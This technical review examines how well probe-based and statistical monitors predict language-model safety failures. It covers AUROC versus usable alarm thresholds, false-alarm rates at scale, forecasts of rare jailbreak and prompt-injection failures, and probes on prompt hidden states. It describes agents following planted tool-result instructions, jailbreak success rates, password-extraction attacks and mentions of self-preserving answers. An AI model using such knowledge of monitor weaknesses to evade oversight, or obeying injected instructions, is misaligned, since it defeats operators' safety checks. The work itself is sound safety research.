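Even an AUROC computed only on early scores doesn't show that a monitor is usable. Gao (2026) argues this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, using tests of probes on language models and agents. In one test, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received tool results containing planted instructions, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would follow them. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

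A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no failures at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose there are 100 harmless cases, and every failure scores higher than 92 of them but lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92. A 5% limit on false alarms allows only five, so the threshold has to be above some of those top eight cases, and therefore above every failure, which means the monitor catches none of them. AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

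The false-alarm rate may also change between validation and use. Two other monitors in the same experiment had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%. But their rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%, a gap that chance does not easily explain.

Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check is applied ten times to a harmless task, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the checks are independent. A false-alarm rate therefore needs a stated unit, which for a product is usually the whole conversation or task.

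Establishing a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. The safest threshold that validation data can supply is the highest score among the harmless cases. With m independent harmless cases, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will score above this threshold is at most 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. For a 1% rate, the same calculation requires 299 cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

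Probes can still be useful. In a test of predicting refusals by a small Llama model, adding hidden states to a text-based monitor raised the share of refusals caught at the 5% budget from 61% to 72%. The agent result comes from one small model and one kind of attack, with 38 failures, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. It shows that an alarm can be useless despite a high AUROC, but not how often that happens.

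### When failures are rare

Suppose a provider monitors one million conversations, and 100 of them will end in full failure. Its monitor warns of 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations. It produces 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.8% of its alarms are true.

In general, with base rate b, share of failures caught s and false-alarm rate f:

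share of alarms that are genuine = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When failures are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the share of failures caught. Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 1%. To make half the alarms genuine while catching 80 failures, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, or about 80 false alarms in the million conversations. Establishing such a rate takes more than 37,000 independent harmless conversations, by Gao's calculation.

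If the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each message, and each conversation had ten messages, about 9.6% of harmless conversations would raise an alarm. The provider would face nearly 96,000 false alarms.

A monitor can be worth having even if only 0.8% of its alarms are genuine. A conversation that sets off an alarm is about 79 times as likely to fail as the average one, and a provider that examined only those conversations, 1% of its traffic, would find 80% of the failures. Whether that is good enough depends on what the provider does after an alarm. An alarm could justify a second automatic check, but it would be a very poor reason to close someone's account.

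### A test of the central hypothesis

PREWARN can't test whether instability on a mild prompt predicts failure on a harsher one, because the two prompts belong to separate chats with no shared onset. The test needs a graded series of prompts on each topic. For email accounts, the series might be:

1. The user has lost the password to their own account.
2. The user wants to open the account of a parent who has died.
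3. The user wants to read a teenage child's email.
4. The user wants to get into a former partner's account.
5. The user wants access to a thousand strangers' accounts.

People should grade the severity of the prompts before any model answers, since otherwise the grades might reflect which prompts models fail on. Researchers could then measure instability on the levels intermediate for each model, say 2 and 3, and full failure on level 5 in fresh chats. Different judges should label the two sets, without seeing each other's labels. A single lenient judge would find both more partial answers on the mild prompts and more failures on the harsh ones, creating a correlation unrelated to the models.

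The measure of instability should include the share of partial answers, which Larsen's Safety Stability Index does not separate from full compliance. The test also needs many samples, because partial answers in a small test may only reflect full failures that it was too small to catch. If a model has no full failures in 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). That limit falls to about 1% after 300 attempts without a full failure, so a link between partial answers and failures under harsh prompts would be much more informative if it still held.

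The next step is to fit a prediction rule on some models and topics, set its threshold on others, and test it once on models and topics used for neither. All five levels of a topic have to be in the same split. Closely related models should be too, because they share training data and probably behave similarly. The number of independent cases is closer to the number of topics and model families than to the number of responses, so even thousands of samples from two models can't show that a signal works on a third.

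The signal would have to beat several alternatives:

- **The plain failure rate.** One prediction uses only the failure rate on the mild prompts and the severity of the harsh one. A second adds instability. The hypothesis predicts that the second does better on new topics and models.
- **Random alarms.** They show how many failures an alarm would precede by luck at the same false-alarm rate.
- **An output monitor.** It scores the same mild responses for harm. If that score predicts the later failures equally well, there is no need to measure instability.
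- **Direct testing.** The researchers spend the same number of samples on the harsh prompts themselves.

Direct testing is the hardest alternative to beat. A developer who can write the harsh prompt can test the model on it instead of predicting the result from a mild prompt. The signal would be valuable mainly where direct testing isn't practical, for instance because the failures are too rare to observe or nobody has thought of the dangerous prompts yet. The experiment should therefore include harsh prompts on which models fail once in thousands of attempts, as well as ones on which they fail half the time.

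Even if the hypothesis is true, the signal could make a poor alarm. Suppose there are 1,000 pairings of a model with a topic, none with a full failure on the mild prompts. In 300 of them the model is unstable, meaning that it often gives partial answers, and 60 of these (20%) go on to fail on the harsh prompt. Of the other 700, 70 (10%) fail. The unstable pairings have twice the risk, which would clearly support the hypothesis. Yet an alarm on all 300 would catch only 60 of the 130 failures, compared with 39 on average for 300 alarms placed at random. It would also raise 240 false alarms among the 870 pairings that stay safe (28%).

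Frequent partial answers could also be associated with *fewer* failures on harsh prompts, if the model gives them because its developer trained it to help with the safe part of a request. Researchers should state in advance which direction they expect, since either one would look like a discovery afterwards.

### Acting on alarms hides the outcomes

Once a monitor is in use, acting on its alarms distorts the record of how well it predicts failures. In the example of a million conversations, suppose the provider ends every conversation as soon as an alarm goes off. This prevents the 80 failures that the monitor warned of. The logs then contain 10,079 alarms, none followed by a failure, and 20 failures, none preceded by an alarm, so the monitor appears never to have been right.

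A monitor that stopped 1% of conversations at random would leave a similar record, with about 99 failures instead of 20. The provider could tell the two monitors apart only by knowing how many failures to expect without a monitor, and that number changes as users and models change. Retraining the monitor on these logs would make the problem worse, because the patterns that preceded its correct alarms would be labelled "safe".

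Hospitals have the same difficulty. Treatment can change the outcome a model predicted, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate problem from leakage and one that better timestamps can't solve. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new sepsis model sent live alerts during the evaluation. An alert could have led to early treatment that prevented sepsis, so that a correct prediction was counted as a false alarm. It could also have caused a false alarm to be counted as correct, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture order and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four health systems, so a large net effect seems unlikely.

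One remedy is to run the monitor for a while without acting on its alarms. Another is to ignore a random sample of its alarms and record what follows. Both give unbiased figures, but they require the provider to let some predicted failures happen, which is hard to defend when the harm is serious.

Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a language model provider can save the prompt state and partial response when an alarm goes off, stop the real conversation, and sample the continuation many times in isolation, where no user sees it. If 40 of 50 continuations turn harmful, the alarm was justified. If only one does, stopping the conversation probably prevented nothing. The provider should do the same with a random sample of conversations without alarms, to estimate how many failures the monitor misses.

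This works best within a single response, where the model alone determines what comes next. Over several turns, someone has to simulate the user, and for an agent, the provider needs a copy of the files, websites and accounts the agent was working with. Real users may persist longer than simulated ones or give up sooner, so these estimates are less certain.

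## Does instability on milder prompts predict failure on harsher ones or in wide use?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether instability on mild prompts predicts full failure better than the failure rate alone does, either on harsher prompts or over many more uses. The nearest studies use other predictors, such as the failure rate, accuracy under mild pressure, or a model's general style of response. They give some idea of how well a model's behaviour in easy conditions predicts its behaviour in hard ones.

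### From the mildest attacks to the harshest

The closest experiment, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), uses a harmless game instead of dangerous requests. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password in its system prompt and told it never to reveal the password. They then tried to extract it with user prompts. Because they could read the model's next-token probabilities, they knew the exact chance that a response would begin with the password, even when that chance was far too small to show up in sampling.

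In one experiment, researchers tried to forecast the worst password leak among 891 prompts from four kinds of attack, using 44 prompts from a fifth, milder kind. They did this by extending the trend in the milder prompts' highest leak probabilities. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Every mild prompt had a leak probability below 0.7%, but among the harshest prompts, which an algorithm had optimised against the model, leak probabilities exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecasts typically missed by nearly four orders of magnitude, compared with just under two when both sets of prompts contained the same mix of attacks.

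The typical error fell to about one order of magnitude when the researchers corrected the forecasts using other passwords that had both mild and harsh results. Such a correction can do well by predicting a similarly high leak for every password, so the smaller error does not show that the mild prompts revealed which passwords were most at risk.

Low risk on mild prompts therefore predicted risk on harsh ones poorly, even when measured exactly. Instability could not have improved the forecast, because with only two outcomes it gives no information beyond the leak probability. The experiment does not show whether partial answers would give a warning, or whether much larger models behave the same way.

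### Does a decline come before the collapse?

If instability builds up as prompts get harsher, a model's results should worsen gradually before they collapse. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests four models on 100 school maths problems, applying seven kinds of pressure at five increasing levels each. It measures mainly correctness, not harm. It defines the collapse point as the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems.

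| Pressure | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding with extra text | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

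The other two kinds, rewording and reformatting, never caused a collapse.

The collapse point alone is not enough to tell whether a model's accuracy declined at milder levels first. o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems, so it counts as collapsed once its accuracy drops below about 78%. It would collapse at level 5 if its accuracy at the five levels were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70%, but also if it were 98% at the first four levels and 70% at the last. Only the first pattern would give a warning before the collapse. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, so there was no milder level at which a warning could have appeared.

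Average accuracy across all seven kinds of pressure falls gently up to level 4, then drops sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and 41% to 46% for the others. The sharp drop comes largely from a change in the questions. For unanswerable questions, where the right response is to point out the problem, the five levels are different types of problem, not increasing strengths of one problem. Level 1 questions omit necessary information, and level 5 questions rest on an impossible premise. The three larger models flagged only 7% to 8% of the impossible premises, while Phi-4 mini, the weakest at the maths itself, flagged 47%.

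The conflicting instructions are closest to a safety test. The mildest suggests using the wrong operation, and the harshest is a fake administrator's command to override the task. All four models collapsed, the two strongest only at the harshest level. But the study collected one answer per test, usually at temperature 0, so it could not measure whether the models' answers had already become unstable at milder levels.

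Any such ladder also assumes that the higher levels are harder for the model, which is not always true in safety tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares plain harmful prompts with versions rewritten as jailbreaks, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points across all the systems tested, but lowered it for three of the five large systems. Those three may have detected the attack or failed to decode the disguised request, or the automatic judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer. For these systems, a warning sign on the plain prompts would have looked like a false alarm, even if the weakness was real.

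### Predicting which models are easy to jailbreak

A model's ordinary behaviour helps predict how susceptible it is to jailbreaks compared with other models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 79 models and converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. They used these vectors to place the models on a map, with models that respond alike close together. They then estimated how often attacks would succeed against a new model from the known success rates for its neighbours on the map.

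They tested this by repeatedly hiding the results of 29 models and using the other 50 to try to identify the most susceptible quarter. The accuracy measure is roughly the share of flagged models that are susceptible, averaged over thresholds. Random flagging would score about 0.25 and perfect flagging 1. Combining the map with the attack success rate on the same few prompts scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, compared with the 2,622 prompts a full test would have used.

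Harmless prompts produced a map about as useful as those from typical categories of harmful prompts. This is the best evidence that behaviour on mild prompts contains information about failure on harsh ones. This may be partly because responses reveal who developed a model, and models from one developer often share safety training. But shared training cannot fully explain the result, because for most categories of prompt the map predicted better than the average for the developer's other models did.

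In the same study, adding the map to the directly measured success rate reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 points with ten, and 0.3 points with 50. So information about general behaviour helped mainly when the direct test was too small to measure the failure rate well. This fits the weaker form of the central hypothesis, in which mild signs only hint at an existing failure rate.

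Helm and colleagues got similar results with 100 system prompts for one model, Gemma 3 4B, whose attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across those prompts. A developer could therefore use the method to choose which configurations to test first, but it cannot show which harsh prompt will make a given configuration fail. It also doesn't use instability, because the map is based on the average response to each prompt, not the variation around it.

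### No unsafe choices, then almost all unsafe

A model can also pass one test perfectly and fail a nearly identical one almost completely. Rodríguez Salgado wrote 100 scenarios for *History Anchors* (2026) in which an agent reads a log of three harmful past actions and chooses the next one from two safe and two unsafe options. In one, the agent has bought a leaked exam paper and studied from it. It can report the leak, hand the matter to an integrity office, quietly keep using the paper, or share the answers.

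Seventeen models chose under a neutral system prompt, and again after Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence requiring them to stay consistent with the strategy in the log. Nine of them show the range of results:

| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
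| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Six of the 17 models made no unsafe choices under the neutral prompt, but their rates ranged from 14% to 98% with the added sentence. A zero rate under the neutral prompt therefore did not predict how often a model would make unsafe choices once the sentence was added. High rates were more informative. Another six models made unsafe choices in at least a third of the scenarios under the neutral prompt, and all of them reached 76% or more with the added sentence.

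Each scenario in the neutral test had two safe options, one slightly less safe than the other, so a model's choice between them might still have been a subtler sign of later failure. Judging by the average harm scores, the four models that later failed almost completely chose the less safe option in 3% to 13% of scenarios. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which mostly resisted, chose it in 18% and 26%. If choosing this option counts as wavering, the models that wavered more later failed less, though six models are too few to establish a pattern.

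These results show a failure with no visible warning in the first condition, but the models may have been unstable even then. Each model answered each scenario once, at temperature 0, so a model that gave a safe action a probability of 60% and an unsafe one 40% in every scenario would have made no unsafe choices. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature would have revealed this instability.

The two conditions also leave a wide gap. Rodríguez Salgado did not try weaker wordings, such as a request to be consistent where reasonable. A second experiment did vary the log, keeping the added sentence but changing the number of harmful past actions. When all the past actions were safe, no model chose unsafely more than 8% of the time, so the sentence alone does not cause the failure. The models then diverged:

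- Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe in 44% of scenarios after one harmful past action and 98% after two.
- GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% with none to 100% after one.

A test with one harmful past action would have given ample warning about Sonnet but almost none about GPT-5.5. Gemini had no intermediate step to test. Even Sonnet's 44% may reflect consistent failure in some scenarios rather than inconsistent behaviour within each scenario.

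The scenarios are artificial. Rodríguez Salgado wrote them and rated the harms alone, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, and recorded choices that no agent carried out. The larger problem for early warning is that the added sentence is a new instruction rather than a stronger version of the same risk, so a model's behaviour without it may not indicate how the model will respond to it.

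### What small tests miss

Wide use is a problem even if real users send exactly the same kinds of prompt as the testers, because they send far more of them. Suppose a test of n independent samples finds no failures. The highest failure rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 100 samples, p is about 3%. A model that failed 3% of the time would fail 30,000 times in a million uses. Much lower rates also matter at that scale:

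| True failure rate | Chance that 100 samples show any failure | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples without a failure.

Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often failed in some of these samples, and most failure-rate estimates settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

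Broadwater does not report how many of the apparently safe prompts later failed, so the size of the problem is unclear. The failures include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. Broadwater also describes failure rates as rising with the number of samples. More sampling raises the share of prompts with at least one failure, but it should not raise the average failure rate, because each new response to a prompt has the same chance of failing. Three samples per prompt can give a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts, but they can't separate a safe prompt from one that fails 5% of the time, because the latter will show no failures in three samples 86% of the time.

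Far deeper sampling finds failures on many more prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports the share of 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One response at temperature 0 | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
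| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models rank in much the same order on single responses as in the deep test, so even a crude failure rate has some predictive value. But it gives little idea of the size of the differences. Phi-4 failed on about three requests in the shallow test and Qwen on about five, yet in the deep test Qwen failed on more than twice as many requests as Phi-4. Rare judging errors also matter in the deep test. If a judge wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, a request that the model always answers safely would still have a 63% chance of appearing in the last column.

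The same study describes importance sampling, a way to measure rare failures with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's hidden states to make harmful responses more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, so a response that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model counts for a thousandth. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

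However, an accurate rate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. In the same study, ordinary rewording that was not meant to attack the model changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94% of altered prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that the model did not refuse.

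*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which replays realistic traffic, can estimate how common a behaviour is, but not when the behaviour is too rare.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

One alternative is to forecast rare failures from how close the test queries come to causing them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed the method that Schwarzer and Niekum later used in the password game. It has four steps:

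1. For each test query, measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, what share of all queries would score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share, and extend it to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

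The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, once the score is high enough.

Suppose that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the query is ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have shown no failures, but the trend among its riskiest queries would have pointed to the higher risk in wider use.

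Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling.

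When the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

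In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Where no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of that answer above 50%, their forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by 0.14 on average. This was only slightly better than the bell-curve method, which was off by 0.18.

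This is good evidence that a measurement taken before any failure appears can forecast failure in wider use. But the measurement is the failure probability itself, in finer detail than counting failures allows. The results don't show that instability or partial answers add any predictive information beyond that probability. The forecasts also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same source, so they cover a larger number of similar queries, not harsher ones. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

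### Why the forecasts can be too low

In 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts, and it did much worse. They used 85,601 prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The risk score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

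These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half the smallest number Jones and colleagues tried, and an offensive first word is a very limited kind of failure. But the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in what users asked can't explain the errors.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance affects which queries end up in the test, and with the usual calculation this tends to make forecasts too high. The line may also fit poorly, because the highest scores can rise faster or slower than it predicts. Finally, the test may miss a rare kind of query, which makes forecasts too low.

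The most serious problem for early warning is that a test can miss a rare kind of query. In the main version of the password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a random test of 44 prompts contained none of them about 87% of the time. In those cases the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts, and a different curve would not help because the sample had no data on the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

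The proposed solution keeps the forecasting method and fine-tunes the model on many sets of prompts to reduce the gap between the forecast from a small test and the worst result in a much larger set. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to reduce leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the error by a factor of about 3.

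Such training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one run without the safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked changes that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. They also checked that the trained models were not just leaking the password later in their responses. In 8,064 longer responses, a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times before this training and never after it. They have tested the training only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and with kinds of prompt that the training data included.

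## Can an unsafe answer be predicted before the model begins to write?

An unsafe answer can sometimes be predicted before the model begins to write, because its hidden states at the last token of the prompt already contain information about how it will respond, and a small classifier can detect some of that information. A prediction made at this point always comes before any unsafe text, whereas De Negri and colleagues found that probes applied during the response could detect nearly every failure and still do so too late. It is harder to show that the classifier predicts the model's behaviour, because it may only be detecting the type of request.

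### How to train a probe on the prompt

Training takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and label each response, for example as refusal or compliance.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, from one chosen layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for prompts that led to compliance and low for the rest.
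4. Test the probe on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

With h for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for a constant, the usual formula for turning the sum into a probability is:

P(compliance) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The last token of the prompt is the natural one to probe because only its hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. When Ashok and May trained probes on tokens from the first quarter of a question, the predictions were little better than guesses, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Probes on early layers also did poorly. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough, and larger models' behaviour was easier to predict, at least among Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

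The probe learns to predict behaviour when the labels in step 1 describe the model's response. Labels that describe the prompt, such as "harmful request", train it to recognise harmful requests instead, regardless of how the model responds.

### Predicting only when confident

In a safety test, Ashok and May told Llama 3.1 8B to refuse malicious requests, then gave it malicious and benign requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. They labelled the responses and trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse. Other probes predicted whether the model would decline a question as unanswerable, break a required format or give an answer it had little confidence in.

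They also predicted the final answer of a model that reasons in writing before it answers. When the probe was confident, they skipped the reasoning and used its prediction. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

A probe that always predicts will sometimes be badly wrong, so the researchers let it abstain, using ideas from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into predictions with a limited error rate. On validation prompts with known outcomes, they looked for the lowest probability cut-off at which at least 90% of the predictions at or above it were right. Suppose 200 validation predictions have a probability of 0.80 or more and 176 of them (88%) are right. The cut-off then has to rise. If 138 of the 150 predictions at 0.85 or more (92%) are right, 0.85 is high enough.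 In use, the probe predicts only when its probability reaches the cut-off, and otherwise the model answers as normal. If no cut-off reaches 90%, the probe never predicts.

| Behaviour | Test data | Cases with a prediction | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | 15% | over 90% |
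| Breaking a required JSON format | Three question sets | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |

Low-confidence answers were the hardest to predict, and the probes made a prediction in only about 4% of cases. They could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't find information the model lacks. That may be too pessimistic, since Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used hidden states from before generation to predict success on maths and coding tasks, with much better results than surface features such as question length gave.

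In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2025, Ashok and May report that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. A summary of the paper gives this as a fall from 30% to 2.7% on WildJailbreak. The reduction is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a system that refused every request would reduce jailbreaks by 100%. It also doesn't show that the probes predicted which attacks would work. A filter that recognised malicious requests and blocked them all could achieve the same reduction without predicting anything about the model.

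### What the error bound covers

The guarantee behind conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new prompts must look like further random draws from the pool that supplied the validation prompts. New users, a new kind of attack or an update to the model can break this condition, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Even when the condition holds, the bound limits only the average error rate over all predictions. Suppose a probe makes 1,000 confident predictions. It is correct on 950 ordinary requests and wrong on 50 jailbreaks, where it predicts that the model will refuse but the model complies. Its error rate is 5%, within a 10% limit, yet it has missed every failure. To limit missed jailbreaks, a developer needs a separate bound on the share of jailbreaks missed, calibrated on jailbreaks.

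The cut-off rule in the first version of the paper is also looser than the theorem the paper cites. The rule accepts the first value that reaches 90% on the validation data, which may be partly luck, so accuracy on new cases can fall somewhat short, as with the 84% in the table.

Ashok and May tested their classification probes on unfamiliar data by training and calibrating them on every dataset except the one used for testing. The probes then saved more computation (81% on average) but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, whereas in the earlier tests they had raised it slightly. The two averages cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, this is what one would expect from probes that stay confident on unfamiliar prompts when they should abstain more often.

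*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that keeps recalibrating by judging prompts over a moving window. After the source of prompts changes, the old data stop influencing the detector within a fixed number of steps, which limits how long they can cause errors. Recalibration doesn't protect the model from the first prompts of a new attack.

### Recognising harm and predicting compliance

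A model can represent a request as harmful and help with it anyway. Liu, He and colleagues call this the recognition–enforcement gap in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained a probe on each layer of seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters to distinguish 1,000 harmful prompts, all sexual image descriptions, from 1,000 matched benign prompts describing scenes at home. They then wrapped harmful requests in role-play, fiction and similar framings.

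The wrappers cut the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of probes on the middle layers by only 6%, so the sign of harm mostly survived in those layers.

This means the probe detects harmful requests well but predicts compliance poorly. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the probe flags 90. If both figures fall by the percentages above, the model refuses about 35 of the wrapped requests and the probe flags about 85. Failures rise from 40 to about 65 while flags fall slightly, so an operator who treated flags as a forecast of failure would wrongly conclude that the model had become a little safer.

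The same probe may work well as a filter for an operator who wants to block harmful requests whether or not the model would have refused them. But it will also block requests the model would have handled well, including by giving safe, limited help.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the depth at which the wrappers take effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden states of a wrapped prompt stayed a fairly constant distance from those of the original through the middle layers. For role-play and similar framings, that distance then increased sharply after layer 25 of 28. This suggests that the choice between refusing and helping forms in the late layers, although the probes show only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

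### The same attack under six system prompts

A cleaner test of predicting compliance uses only harmful requests. A probe that only recognised harm would score no better than 0.5, because there would be no harmless prompts to separate out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They compared the default state with five others, each created by a system prompt that describes an open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic personality and doesn't mention safety.

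Plain harmful requests failed in every personality state, but personality could greatly change how often jailbreak attacks succeeded. One attack, which appends an optimised string to the request, succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B in the default state and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The effects differed between models and attacks, so no personality was safe or unsafe in general.

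For the probe, Park and colleagues tested 50 requests on Llama 2 13B in each of the six states, always with the same attack text and at temperature 0. Of the 300 examples, 56 were successful jailbreaks. The attack's success rate ranged from 6% in the agreeable state to 38% in the open state, and was 14% in the default state. A probe on the last prompt token separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. The average position of a state's 50 prompts along the probe's learned axis also had a correlation of 0.94 with that state's success rate.

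These numbers probably overstate how well the probe would do on new requests, because the test examples were not independent of the training ones. The researchers split the 300 examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. They don't describe keeping the six copies of each request together. If the split was random, the chance that all six copies of a request landed in the same part is about 1 in 3,000. So for nearly every test example, the probe would have been trained on the same request and attack text under another system prompt, along with the result. It could score well by learning which of the 50 requests are easy to jailbreak.

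The results by layer add to this suspicion. The AUROC was 0.971 at layer 4, practically the same as in the middle and at the end of the network. If the decision forms late, as the work of Liu and colleagues suggests, a probe at such an early layer should predict it less well. A probe that identified familiar requests from their wording would work just as well there as at later layers.

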